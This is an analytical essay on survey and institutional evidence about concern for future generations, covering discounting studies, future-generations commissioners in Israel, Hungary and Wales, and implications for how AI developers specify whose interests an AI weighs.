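In 2003 the researcher Shane Frederick used seven methods to ask 401 people about present and future lives, and many of the methods showed no preference for the present generation. *How to measure discount rates?*, by Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, describes his comparison. People discounted future lives less when they supplied the number that would make two programmes equally good than when they chose between programmes with fixed numbers. Frederick suspected that offering a choice between 100 lives now and a larger number later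 hints that later lives ought to count for less, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask.

One of his questions offered a programme that would save 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and another that would save 100 in each of three generations: the respondent's own, their children's and their grandchildren's. About 80 percent chose the second, according to Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*

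This result is hard to express as a weight on later lives. Suppose someone counts a life in their children's generation at *b* and one in their grandchildren's generation at *c*. The first programme is then worth 300 and the second 100 × (1 + *b* + *c*). The first is better if they discount later lives even slightly, and the two are tied if they count all lives equally. The 80 percent may therefore have wanted to share the benefit fairly between generations, and a model that only adds up weighted lives leaves that out.

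Graham and colleagues asked nearly 10,000 British adults similar questions in face-to-face interviews between 2013 and 2015. The interviewer described three health policies that cost the same and would run for 30 years.

| Policy | Lives saved in your generation | In your children's generation | In your grandchildren's generation | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 13% |
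| B | none | 3 million | 3 million | 26% |
| C | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 54% |

To check whether people had picked policy C just because its shares were equal, the researchers changed it to save 1 million, 2 million and 3 million lives, so that later generations got more. It still attracted 51 percent, while support for policy A rose to 23 percent. They also asked about policies to prevent disastrous floods, in case the mention of grandchildren's lives had made people unusually generous. Support for the policy that favoured the respondent's own generation rose, but only to around 30 percent.

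Compared with policy A, the original policy C gives up a million lives in the respondent's own generation to save a million in their grandchildren's. Most British respondents were therefore willing to trade lives one for one across two generations, or roughly 60 years. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent wanted eleven lives saved 50 years from now in exchange for one life today.

The difference probably comes more from the questions than from the countries. "Your grandchildren's generation" makes people think of their own family, and some of that generation may already be alive, whereas "lives 100 years from now" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. An AI that learned people's concern from the British answers could overestimate how much they care about strangers in 2226.

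The results for parents also differed between the two surveys. In the American survey, having children under 18 at home raised a respondent's discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points for horizons of 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues think these parents wanted to protect their children while they were still young. In Britain, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than parents to choose the health policy that favoured their own generation. Love for their children seems to have led parents to favour the present when the programme helped anyone alive now, and the future when the interviewer mentioned the children's generation separately.

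### Discount rates for a person's own future

The 2002 review behind Baum's range of discount rates mostly covers choices about a person's own money or health. Someone who takes 100 dollars now instead of 150 next year may doubt that the money will come, expect inflation, or expect to be richer by then. None of these is a reason to think that people born later matter less. The review suggests that without these influences, the true preference for earlier benefits might be much weaker than the measured rates imply, and perhaps zero.

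The review does show how much the wording of a question can change the answer. When researchers asked what sum in 30 years would be as good as 100 dollars today, the median answer was 10,000 dollars, which makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one. When they asked what sum today would be as good as 100 dollars in 30 years, the median answer was 50 dollars, which makes a future dollar worth half a present one. If a designer used these fractions as weights in the mineral case, the 50 units would count for 0.5 or 25, and the AI would use up the mineral under the first weight but save it under the second.

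Hardisty and colleagues ran their own comparison, asking 516 people to weigh a $300 rebate or charge now against other amounts up to 50 years later. Under the formula they fitted, a dollar gained in ten years was worth about 12 cents today when people named the matching amount themselves, and about 4 cents when a computer led them through a series of choices. A dollar lost in ten years counted for about 40 cents by the first method. The study did not ask about later generations, but people might likewise care more about taking the mineral away from them than about leaving it to them as a gift.

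Hardisty and colleagues found that choices between fixed amounts, which show more discounting than some other methods, were easier for people to understand and better at predicting real behaviour, such as whether someone smoked. If the same holds for choices about future lives, the answers that show little concern could be a better guide to what people will do, which could weaken the case for indirect standing.

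### Concern that costs nothing

People express much more concern for future generations when no one else loses from their answer. In *New study*, which Good Good Good republished in 2026, the psychologists Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos describe two surveys of American adults, with 1,000 respondents in total. In one, participants saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and marked which ones deserved moral concern. On average, their concern reached about 28 generations, or 700 years. They thought society should consider about 16 generations in collective decisions, and elected officials about 17.

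The people of 2226 are eight generations away, so this measure easily includes them. But including them does not show how much a person thinks they count. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent could believe that people a century away deserve some concern and still value one life today as much as 44 of theirs. The average could also combine very different views. If 56 percent of people marked all 50 later generations and the rest marked none, the average would be 28.

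Martínez and Winter found similar goodwill when they asked about the law. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they had 1,061 American adults rate how much the legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). For people living more than 100 years from now, the average ratings were 25 for current protection and 63 for desired protection. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), their post on Verfassungsblog, notes that 63 is about the level of protection respondents think people living now already have, and concludes that protecting the long-term future is a "democratic mandate".

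That conclusion is too strong, because participants wanted more protection for every group listed except corporations, and the question didn't require them to trade one group's protection for another's. A voter could favour 63 points of protection for the distant future and still oppose a tax to pay for it.

Concern also seems to decline much more slowly with distance in time when people rate it on a scale than when they make trade-offs. Martínez and Winter's respondents gave an average rating of 70 to people who will be born within the next 100 years, only 7 points more than to those who will live later. In the American life-saving surveys, the median weight fell from 0.43 at five years to 0.02 at a hundred. Designers who relied on ratings would conclude that living people's concern protects distant generations nearly as well as near ones, whereas the trade-offs suggest that it protects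 them far less.

Support for protecting future people extends beyond the United States. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports on 2,938 people in ten countries, including Chile, Japan and South Africa. They widely favoured more legal protection for future people, and in some lawmaking scenarios they put future people's interests ahead of those of the living. These scenarios are better evidence than ratings because participants had to weigh one group's interests against the other's, but they had nothing of their own at stake.

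People may care about future generations and still be unwilling to pay for policies meant to help them. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, note that people may reject climate policies because they doubt the policies will work. A competent AI could remove much of this doubt, so weak support for today's policies may understate the concern for future people that it could act on. The laboratory games avoid this problem because participants know what their sacrifice will do for the next group, but many still keep the money.

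### Future people, animals and digital minds

Martínez and Winter also asked their survey respondents which groups, among future humans and other beings, include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases.

| Group | Current protection (0–100) | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country now | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
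| People in other countries | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| People born within 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People living after that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| AI that feels pleasure and pain | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Respondents wanted animals to have slightly more protection than future humans and much more than sentient AI, even though they were told to assume that the AI could feel pleasure and pain. Evidently, many people do not think the capacity to suffer is enough to justify the protection they would give a human or an animal.

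People gave animals a high rating of 73, which is hard to reconcile with factory farming. So ratings of 63 for people in the distant future and 50 for sentient AI may not guarantee them much protection either.

The answers about lawsuits show that people can want to protect a group without giving it a legal claim of its own. Only 41 percent would let people in the distant future sue, compared with 67 percent for corporations, although respondents wanted corporations to have the least protection of any group. They may have thought that people who do not exist yet, unlike corporations, cannot hire a lawyer. An AI could give future people direct standing without requiring them to appear anywhere, so these answers are weak evidence about whether the public would want that.

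Other surveys find somewhat more goodwill towards digital minds. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey questioned 3,500 Americans in nationally representative samples in 2021 and 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Moral concern for AI welfare rose between the two, and 38 percent of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, advises caution about a trend based on two rounds.

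Martínez and Winter recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In 2024, the Sentience Institute compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found that the Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, even after adjustment for demographic differences. Martínez and Winter's figures for AI may therefore be a little low. But even in the nationally representative sample, most people did not support legal rights for an AI that could suffer.

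In Martínez and Winter's survey, sentient AI scored low even without mention of distance in time, and future people scored lower than people in the country now, even though both are human. A digital mind in 2226 would be both non-human and distant in time. The survey did not cover such minds, or animals not yet born, so expecting living people's concern to protect them goes beyond the evidence.

### What information and reflection might change

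Most respondents gave these answers after a few moments' thought, so the answers are a poor guide to idealized concern. The closest evidence on idealized concern comes from studies that test whether particular information or appeals change how much people care.

People's concern for future generations appears to depend a good deal on how certain they are that they can help. In six studies with 5,095 Americans, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) offered choices between saving fewer people now and more people in the future, and varied how certain the future rescue was to succeed. Greater uncertainty led participants to favour the present. Expected value explains some of this preference, since a 10 percent chance of saving ten people saves one person on average. But uncertainty had a stronger effect for more distant generations, which expected value alone would not explain. Further experiments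 indicated that the feeling of certainty causes the concern, rather than resulting from it.

This is mildly encouraging for CEV. Extrapolated people would know more about the consequences of an action, and a superintelligence might be able to make a benefit in 2226 nearly certain. If people now neglect those living in 2226 mainly because they feel unable to affect them, better information could greatly increase their concern. It could also reduce their concern if they learned that most attempts to help people 200 years away do nothing.

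Moral appeals have had less consistent effects. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) summarize earlier experiments in which people engaged more in various kinds of pro-environmental behaviour after being prompted to think about how later generations would remember them. People who feel responsible for future generations also tend to act more pro-environmentally, but experiments that tried to increase this feeling had inconclusive results. The desire to be remembered well is an unreliable basis for protecting the people of 2226, because they will have forgotten nearly everyone alive today.

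People may also keep quiet about their concern for future generations because they underestimate how many others share it, and their silence makes the concern look rarer still. In Law and Syropoulos's surveys, respondents guessed that the average American's moral concern reached 21 generations, when the actual average was 28. Law et al. (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future*, study this kind of error as "pluralistic ignorance", in which people misjudge how common their own view is. CEV would avoid this error because it would be based on each person's own wishes, not on their beliefs about what other people want.

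It is less clear whether more reflection would extend concern to every kind of future being. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) found that people who strongly believe in protecting the distant future also care more than the general population about present people, outgroups and nature. This is some evidence that concern for the future does not come at the expense of other groups. But generous people may simply hold both attitudes, so someone who came to care about the future through reflection might not also start caring about nature.

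Comparing legal academics with the public gives a rough idea of how people who know more about a subject differ from people who know less. Martínez and Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world, who, like the American public, wanted much more protection for the distant future than they thought it had. About 75 percent also thought that law could predictably affect the world more than 100 years from now, and 41 percent thought it could do so more than 1,000 years from now. But in a separate survey of American law professors, just over 6 percent thought that any artificially intelligent beings counted as persons under the law, while 33 percent of the public said so of sentient AI. The professors were probably answering a narrower question about what "person" means in law, and years spent thinking about whether a machine can suffer might have changed their views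 differently.

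## What governments and AI developers have done about future people

Democracies have always made laws that affect people who are not yet born and so cannot vote. In 1996 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that interests without a vote can still count, because sympathetic voters include them among their own. For example, someone who wants clean rivers for their grandchildren votes for clean rivers, and the grandchildren benefit although nobody represents them. Some governments have also tried appointing an official to speak for future generations and giving that official legal powers.

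### Votes cast by people who care

In *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, Könczöl (2013) starts, like Goodin, from the view that future people do not yet have rights or interests, which makes it hard to see how anyone could represent them. But living people care about future people, and he wants to base institutions on that concern.

*Future People, the All Affected Principle* makes the bolder claim that we cannot affect people several generations away, except those whom our ordinary concern for close descendants already covers. This is meant to answer an objection to the all affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. If decisions affect people who do not exist, the principle seems to require the impossible. One argument for the paper's claim relies on the non-identity problem. But even if burying waste changes who is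 alive when it leaks, a government can still choose between a future in which people are poisoned and one in which they are not. If the leak is 150 years away, concern for close descendants gives the government little reason to prevent the poisoning.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson raises a similar worry about family ties. In *Representing future generations* (Thompson, 2010), he accepts that citizens care about their children and grandchildren, but points out that many policies have their largest effects a century or more later. He also objects to the argument that politicians who serve voters must serve distant generations too, because voters have a "moral interest" in those generations' welfare. Thompson thinks this argument either presents a moral duty as self-interest or leaves future people dependent on whatever interest the living happen to take in them.

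Elections may also be a poor way of turning concern into policy. Thompson says that politicians hold office for a few years and want results they can point to before they leave. He also thinks that older voters, who are numerous, win benefits that today's children will pay for without being able to expect as much in return. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, a binding vote protected later groups very well, but those voters decided directly how much to take instead of electing someone who would want another term.

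The alternatives to democracy seem worse for future people. *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, reports that democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, managing public finances and providing early childhood education. This could be partly because democracies tend to be richer. Democracies could also do better than autocracies and still treat future people badly.

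### Trustees for people who cannot vote

One proposal is to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, but it is difficult to decide who should elect them. Thompson discusses a plan by the political theorist Andrew Dobson to let members of environmental groups elect them, which would give those members two votes each while everyone else had one. Another theorist, Kristian Ekeli, would give every citizen a second vote for special representatives, who could delay legislation. That keeps votes equal, but the government would have to decide which parties were sincerely devoted to the future and so could put up candidates.

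Thompson thinks all such plans fail because they try to make these representatives resemble ordinary ones, who answer to real constituents. He prefers independent trustees modeled on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people. His trustees could temporarily stop a government's action, but a court would have to review their challenge. They could also make the government publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any damage it was about to do.

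These trustees would protect only the democratic process, leaving later citizens at least as much control over their collective decisions as citizens have now. Thompson limits their role because he doubts that anyone can know much about what people will want in the distant future, although it seems safe to assume that they will not want toxic chemicals or foul air. Whatever they want, they will need some way to make decisions together. He also considers a stricter version, in which each generation gives later ones as much control as it can without reducing its own, but he worries that this could be too demanding.

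This avoids the problem of an appointee of 1800 guessing the opinions of people in 2000, and makes it easier to defend the trustees against the charge that they are pushing their own politics. But they would have no grounds to object in the mineral case, because a society could use up the whole deposit and still leave the people of 2226 a healthy parliament and free, well-informed debate. It is odd that Thompson's trustees could do so little about exhausted resources, since he mentions them as a reason to worry about democracy's neglect of the future.

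### Consideration without representation

Other writers would rather have ordinary politicians think harder about the future than give anyone special powers to represent future people. *Future generations in democracy* (2015) argues that such representation has democratic drawbacks that its supporters overlook: it gives some living people more influence than others, may distort debate, and reduces living citizens' freedom to govern themselves. On this view, debate should be impartial and give enough weight to the interests of everyone affected.

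Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, also worries that future people would outnumber the living if they counted equally. He suggests that politicians instead represent today's children properly, without giving them the vote. Children are already subject to the law, and he argues that future children will share some of their interests.

This should work well for schools and for any damage that begins soon. It works less well for the waste, because a child born today will be dead before the containers leak. Children also have no special interest in leaving the mineral alone, and may even benefit from using it.

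Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, distinguishes two ways politics can fail future people. One is misrepresentation, where people get future interests wrong through ignorance or bias, or because it suits them. The other is negligence, where people fail to give those interests proper consideration, sometimes despite understanding them. She expects that including a wide range of people in debate will help with misrepresentation but may do less about negligence, particularly when living people have to give something up.

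In the mineral case, telling voters that later people will lose 5 units when they will lose 50 would misrepresent the loss. A good debate could correct that, but voters could accept the figure of 50 and still prefer 10 units for themselves.

Setälä also has doubts about what Goodin later called "deliberation within", where people imagine the views of those who are absent. This is a rather poor substitute for hearing from real people, because imagined people can't object when somebody gets their views wrong unless the person imagining them thinks of the objection.

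### Israel's power to delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, the commission's account of its work, includes the text of the law that established it. The law required the Knesset to send the commissioner every bill. If he thought a bill had particular relevance for future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and give him reasonable time to prepare an assessment. A summary then went to the full parliament with the bill. He could also demand documents from public bodies, although a minister could withhold them on grounds such as national security.

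The commissioner could not veto anything, but his right to reasonable time let him delay things, and this was his most important power. In *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (Smith, 2019), the first and only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, explains that using it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He therefore used it rarely and behind the scenes.

A power to delay gives future people some weight whether or not politicians care about them, but that weight is limited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government would lose 3 units from a delay, 1 from using better containers for the waste, and 10 from leaving the mineral in the ground. It would agree to the better containers to avoid the delay, but it would accept the delay rather than leave the mineral in the ground.

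The commission's account of its activities includes work on protecting the Mediterranean coast and on water policy. The commissioner also sat on a steering committee for a compulsory pension law, after pension funds had run up large deficits. This work suits such an office, but a list of activities does not show what would have happened without it. A pension law also helps people who are already working, so it is a weak test of whether politicians will make sacrifices for people not yet born.

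Shoham's term ended in 2006, and nobody replaced him. Members of the Knesset brought a bill to abolish the commission. According to a later review by the Knesset's research centre, which Smith quotes, their two main reasons were that the office cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes one member who complained that the commission had failed to separate providing facts from deciding what was morally good or bad.

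In a related complaint, some religious members asked what gave Shoham the right to speak for future generations, since they suspected that his idea of what those generations needed was secular. He answered that he only wanted to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith does not think this answers the complaint, because people who disagree about religion also disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. The complaint may have been convenient for politicians who disliked delays, but it was also fair, because Israelis alive in 2226 could be more or less religious than Shoham expected.

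In 2021, five legislators proposed a new commission in a private bill, the *Future Generations Commission Bill*. It defined future generations as people not yet born who will belong to the state's population. This definition excluded animals and future people outside that population.

### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2008. According to Smith, the office had stronger legal powers than Israel's but a narrower field, mainly the environment. The commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate citizens' complaints, suspend decisions by public authorities, and ask the highest courts to review laws that might breach the constitutional duty to protect the environment for future generations.

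He never used that last power. His staff was too small to sustain it, and he thought using it would turn an office meant to oversee the government into one that governed. Most of the work came from the public, who sent more than 200 substantial complaints a year. Fülöp told Smith that he therefore had no need to invent problems or impose his own vision.

Relying on complaints partly answers Shoham's critics, because someone other than the commissioner chooses the subjects. But only living people can complain. If a village wins a complaint against a polluting factory next door, its future inhabitants will benefit too, but nobody is likely to complain about a leak that will start in 150 years and 200 kilometres away.

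A new constitution in 2011 turned the office into a deputy post under Hungary's general ombudsman, with a tiny staff. The deputy could not investigate or give an opinion without the general ombudsman's agreement. Smith reports that the commissioner had clashed with wealthy supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, in prominent cases. But Fidesz was then removing checks on its power throughout the state, so the office might have lost its independence even without these clashes. It may have survived only because politicians came to see protecting future generations and the environment as a nationalist cause.

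### The Welsh duty to think ahead

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 instead requires public bodies themselves to try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. According to Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* (2026), the Act now covers 56 bodies, including the Welsh ministers. Each sets its own objectives, takes steps to meet them and reports on its progress every year.

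A Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, advises these bodies, reviews their work and recommends changes. The commissioner cannot delay a bill, as Shoham could, or suspend a decision, as Fülöp could. Sophie Howe took up the post in 2016, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

The Act formally gives future people direct standing, because the duty applies whether or not anyone in a particular health board or council cares about later generations. But the Act does not specify how much weight future people should get. A public body that carefully considers people living in 2226 and then decides against them may have done everything the Act requires.

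A 2019 court case showed how hard the Act is to enforce. Residents of Neath Port Talbot tried to use it to stop their council from closing a school. A High Court judge described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and thought judicial review was not the right way to apply it. Howe replied that the case was at a very early stage and set no precedent. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, defend the Act against critics who call it merely aspirational. Carnegie UK cites their point that some of the Act's duties, such as setting objectives, are ordinary legal obligations that a court could enforce. That is true, but enforcing a duty to set objectives does not by itself make a council give anything up.

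The Act has influenced policies including a 20-mile-an-hour speed limit on residential streets and free meals for all primary school children, both of which help people alive now. The Welsh government's decision to cancel a relief road for the M4 motorway looks more like a sacrifice, since present drivers went without the new road. Carnegie UK says there is little agreement on whether the Act caused such decisions or ministers would have made them anyway.

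Carnegie UK also notes that well-being in Wales has not improved in the three years since it began tracking it, and is no better overall than in the rest of the United Kingdom. This is disappointing for a well-being law, but it is weak evidence about whether the law helps future generations, because a country making real sacrifices for the people of 2226 might well have lower well-being today.

Carnegie UK repeats a more telling remark, that the Act has been an "excuse for good people to do the right thing". The Act is useful to a council officer who already cares about the long term, because they can point to it in a meeting without sounding eccentric. So it works mostly by helping people act on concern they already have, and does much less where people lack that concern.

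### Do these offices survive when they cost something?

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011 in its original form | Since 2016 |
| Subjects | Most domestic policy | Mainly the environment | The work of 56 public bodies |
| Strongest power | Time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill | Suspending official decisions and going to court | Reviewing public bodies and recommending changes |
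| Outcome | No successor appointed | Became a deputy post with few powers | Still operating, under its second commissioner |

The two offices that could obstruct the government lasted for one commissioner each, and the one that can only advise has lasted for ten years. With three cases this could be a coincidence, but Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, finds something similar among eight independent offices of this kind, four of which governments dismantled. Rose concludes that offices which can "not only bark but also bite live dangerously", and that the safest are neither too strong nor too weak and have a roughly equal mutual dependence with politicians.

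Rose finds that countries have managed to set up such offices even in unfavourable conditions. He also discusses an objection from philosophers who doubt that a strong office could exist, since voters who care too little about the future would seem to have no reason to create an office to make them care more. Israel did create one, and a Knesset document explained that politicians sometimes deal with today's problems in the hope that any later trouble will fall to another government. People can know this about themselves and want to be stopped, like someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party.

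Keeping an office for future people is harder than creating one, because the government may later want to abolish it. Suppose the office wins a concession on each of 20 bills, and the government loses 1 unit each time, while abolishing the office would lose it 5 units through bad publicity. Each concession is small enough to accept, but together they add up to four times the loss from abolishing the office. The government has no such reason to abolish an office that wins nothing, so an office's survival is not good evidence that it protects anybody.

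An office could protect itself by making itself politically harder to abolish. Smith explains that this is difficult because the people it serves do not exist yet and few lobby groups see it as the best way to get what they want. He recommends involving the public, especially through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who have time to study and discuss a question. This would also bring in more than one person's idea of what future generations need. The Welsh commissioner consulted 1,300 people about her first strategic plan, though she did not publish who they were or how deeply they took part.

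If this works, the office survives because living people have become attached to it. That is a good reason to do it, but future people then depend on living people's concern again, this time for the office.

Another remedy is to write the office into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority cannot remove it. But this would weaken Smith's defence of these offices. He answers the charge that they are undemocratic largely by pointing out that elected politicians created them by law and can abolish them by law. Making an office easier to abolish strengthens this defence but limits what the office can do for people born long after those politicians have retired.

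None of these cases is a clean test of how much voters care about future people. Politicians ended the Israeli and Hungarian offices, and most citizens may hardly have noticed. But citizens apparently did not mind enough to prevent it, even though people in surveys say they want much more legal protection for future generations.

### The United Nations

National offices are also an odd way to protect people in the distant future, because nobody knows which country those people will live in. Thompson points out that the citizens of a democracy several centuries from now could just as easily be descended from foreigners as from its present citizens. The Israeli bill of 2021 would have protected all future Israelis, whatever their ancestry, but a government that cares only about its own future population has no reason to stop its waste from leaking across the border.

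Thompson therefore thinks that an international trustee will eventually be necessary. When he wrote in 2010, member states had blocked every formal proposal for a United Nations guardian for future generations. In September 2024 they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which states what governments intend but, unlike a treaty, does not bind them. That month the School of International Futures, a non-profit, published an *Implementation Handbook for the UN Declaration on Future Generations* (Jackson, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). The handbook, which Howe co-wrote, aims to learn from what individual countries have tried.

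If governments follow up on the declaration by creating national offices, those offices will face the same difficulty as the ones in Israel and Hungary. The UN has the right scope for the problem, but it depends on the cooperation of national governments, which answer to living people.

### Rules that AI developers write for themselves

A company that trains an AI decides whose values the AI will follow, and it can change that decision for the next version without a vote. Its customers and investors are all living people. Thompson's explanation of why politicians neglect the future probably also applies to a company that has to release a better product within a few months.

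Training a chatbot on annotators' choices gives future people indirect standing at most. Developers can also give a model written principles, and small differences in wording then matter a good deal. Suppose that a developer tells a model to do what its users would want after careful thought. That gives future people indirect standing. If the developer tells it to avoid serious harm to anyone, whenever they live, they have direct standing, although the model still has to work out how much weight to give them. "Avoid harming others" could mean either, depending on whether "others" includes people who do not exist yet. (These wordings are invented.)

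A model may also fail to follow the principles its developer writes. Welsh public bodies have had a clear duty to consider future generations for ten years, but Carnegie UK finds that change has been more limited than many people hoped. Similarly, a developer could write good principles about the people of 2226 and train a model that ignores those people whenever a user is in a hurry.

Someone could test this by giving a model many versions of the mineral case. The people who need the mineral later would be living 20 years from now in some versions and 200 years from now in others, with everything else the same. If the model's advice changed, it would be discounting people for being born later. The tester could then vary the user, with one saying they care deeply about future generations and another saying they do not care at all. If the model recommended saving the mineral only to the user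 who cares, it would be giving future people indirect standing, whatever its written principles were. Good answers would still not establish what the model would do when it was managing a real mine and nobody had mentioned future generations.

A developer could ask the public to help write the principles. Smith's reasons for using randomly chosen citizens apply here, because an assembly with time to study the question might think further ahead than people do when they rate a chatbot's answers. But Setälä's distinction also applies, because the members could correct one another's mistakes about what later people will need and still vote to give them very little. Inviting more people, or people from more countries, would make the process fairer to the living but wouldn't remove that risk.

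Arrow thought that each generation is allowed to favour itself, but Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, use another of Goodin's arguments to suggest that institutions have less excuse for partiality than individuals do. We expect a mother to put her own children first, but we would object if she did so while writing the law on school admissions. An AI that advises millions of people, or runs things for them, seems more like an institution than a parent. So even someone who thinks we may each care less about people living in 2226 has some reason not to build that preference into an AI.

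Barrett and Schmidt also mention that a very powerful AI might keep its original goals for a very long time. Unlike the Knesset's commissioner, such an AI could go on protecting future people after living people no longer wanted to pay for it. But Smith defends government offices on the grounds that elected officials can take away their powers, and that defence would not apply to such an AI.

Thompson's trustees would object to such an AI because later generations would have less control over their own affairs than we have over ours. The trustees would want people in 2226 to be able to change its goals. But people in 2100 could then change its goals too, and might decide they needed the mineral.
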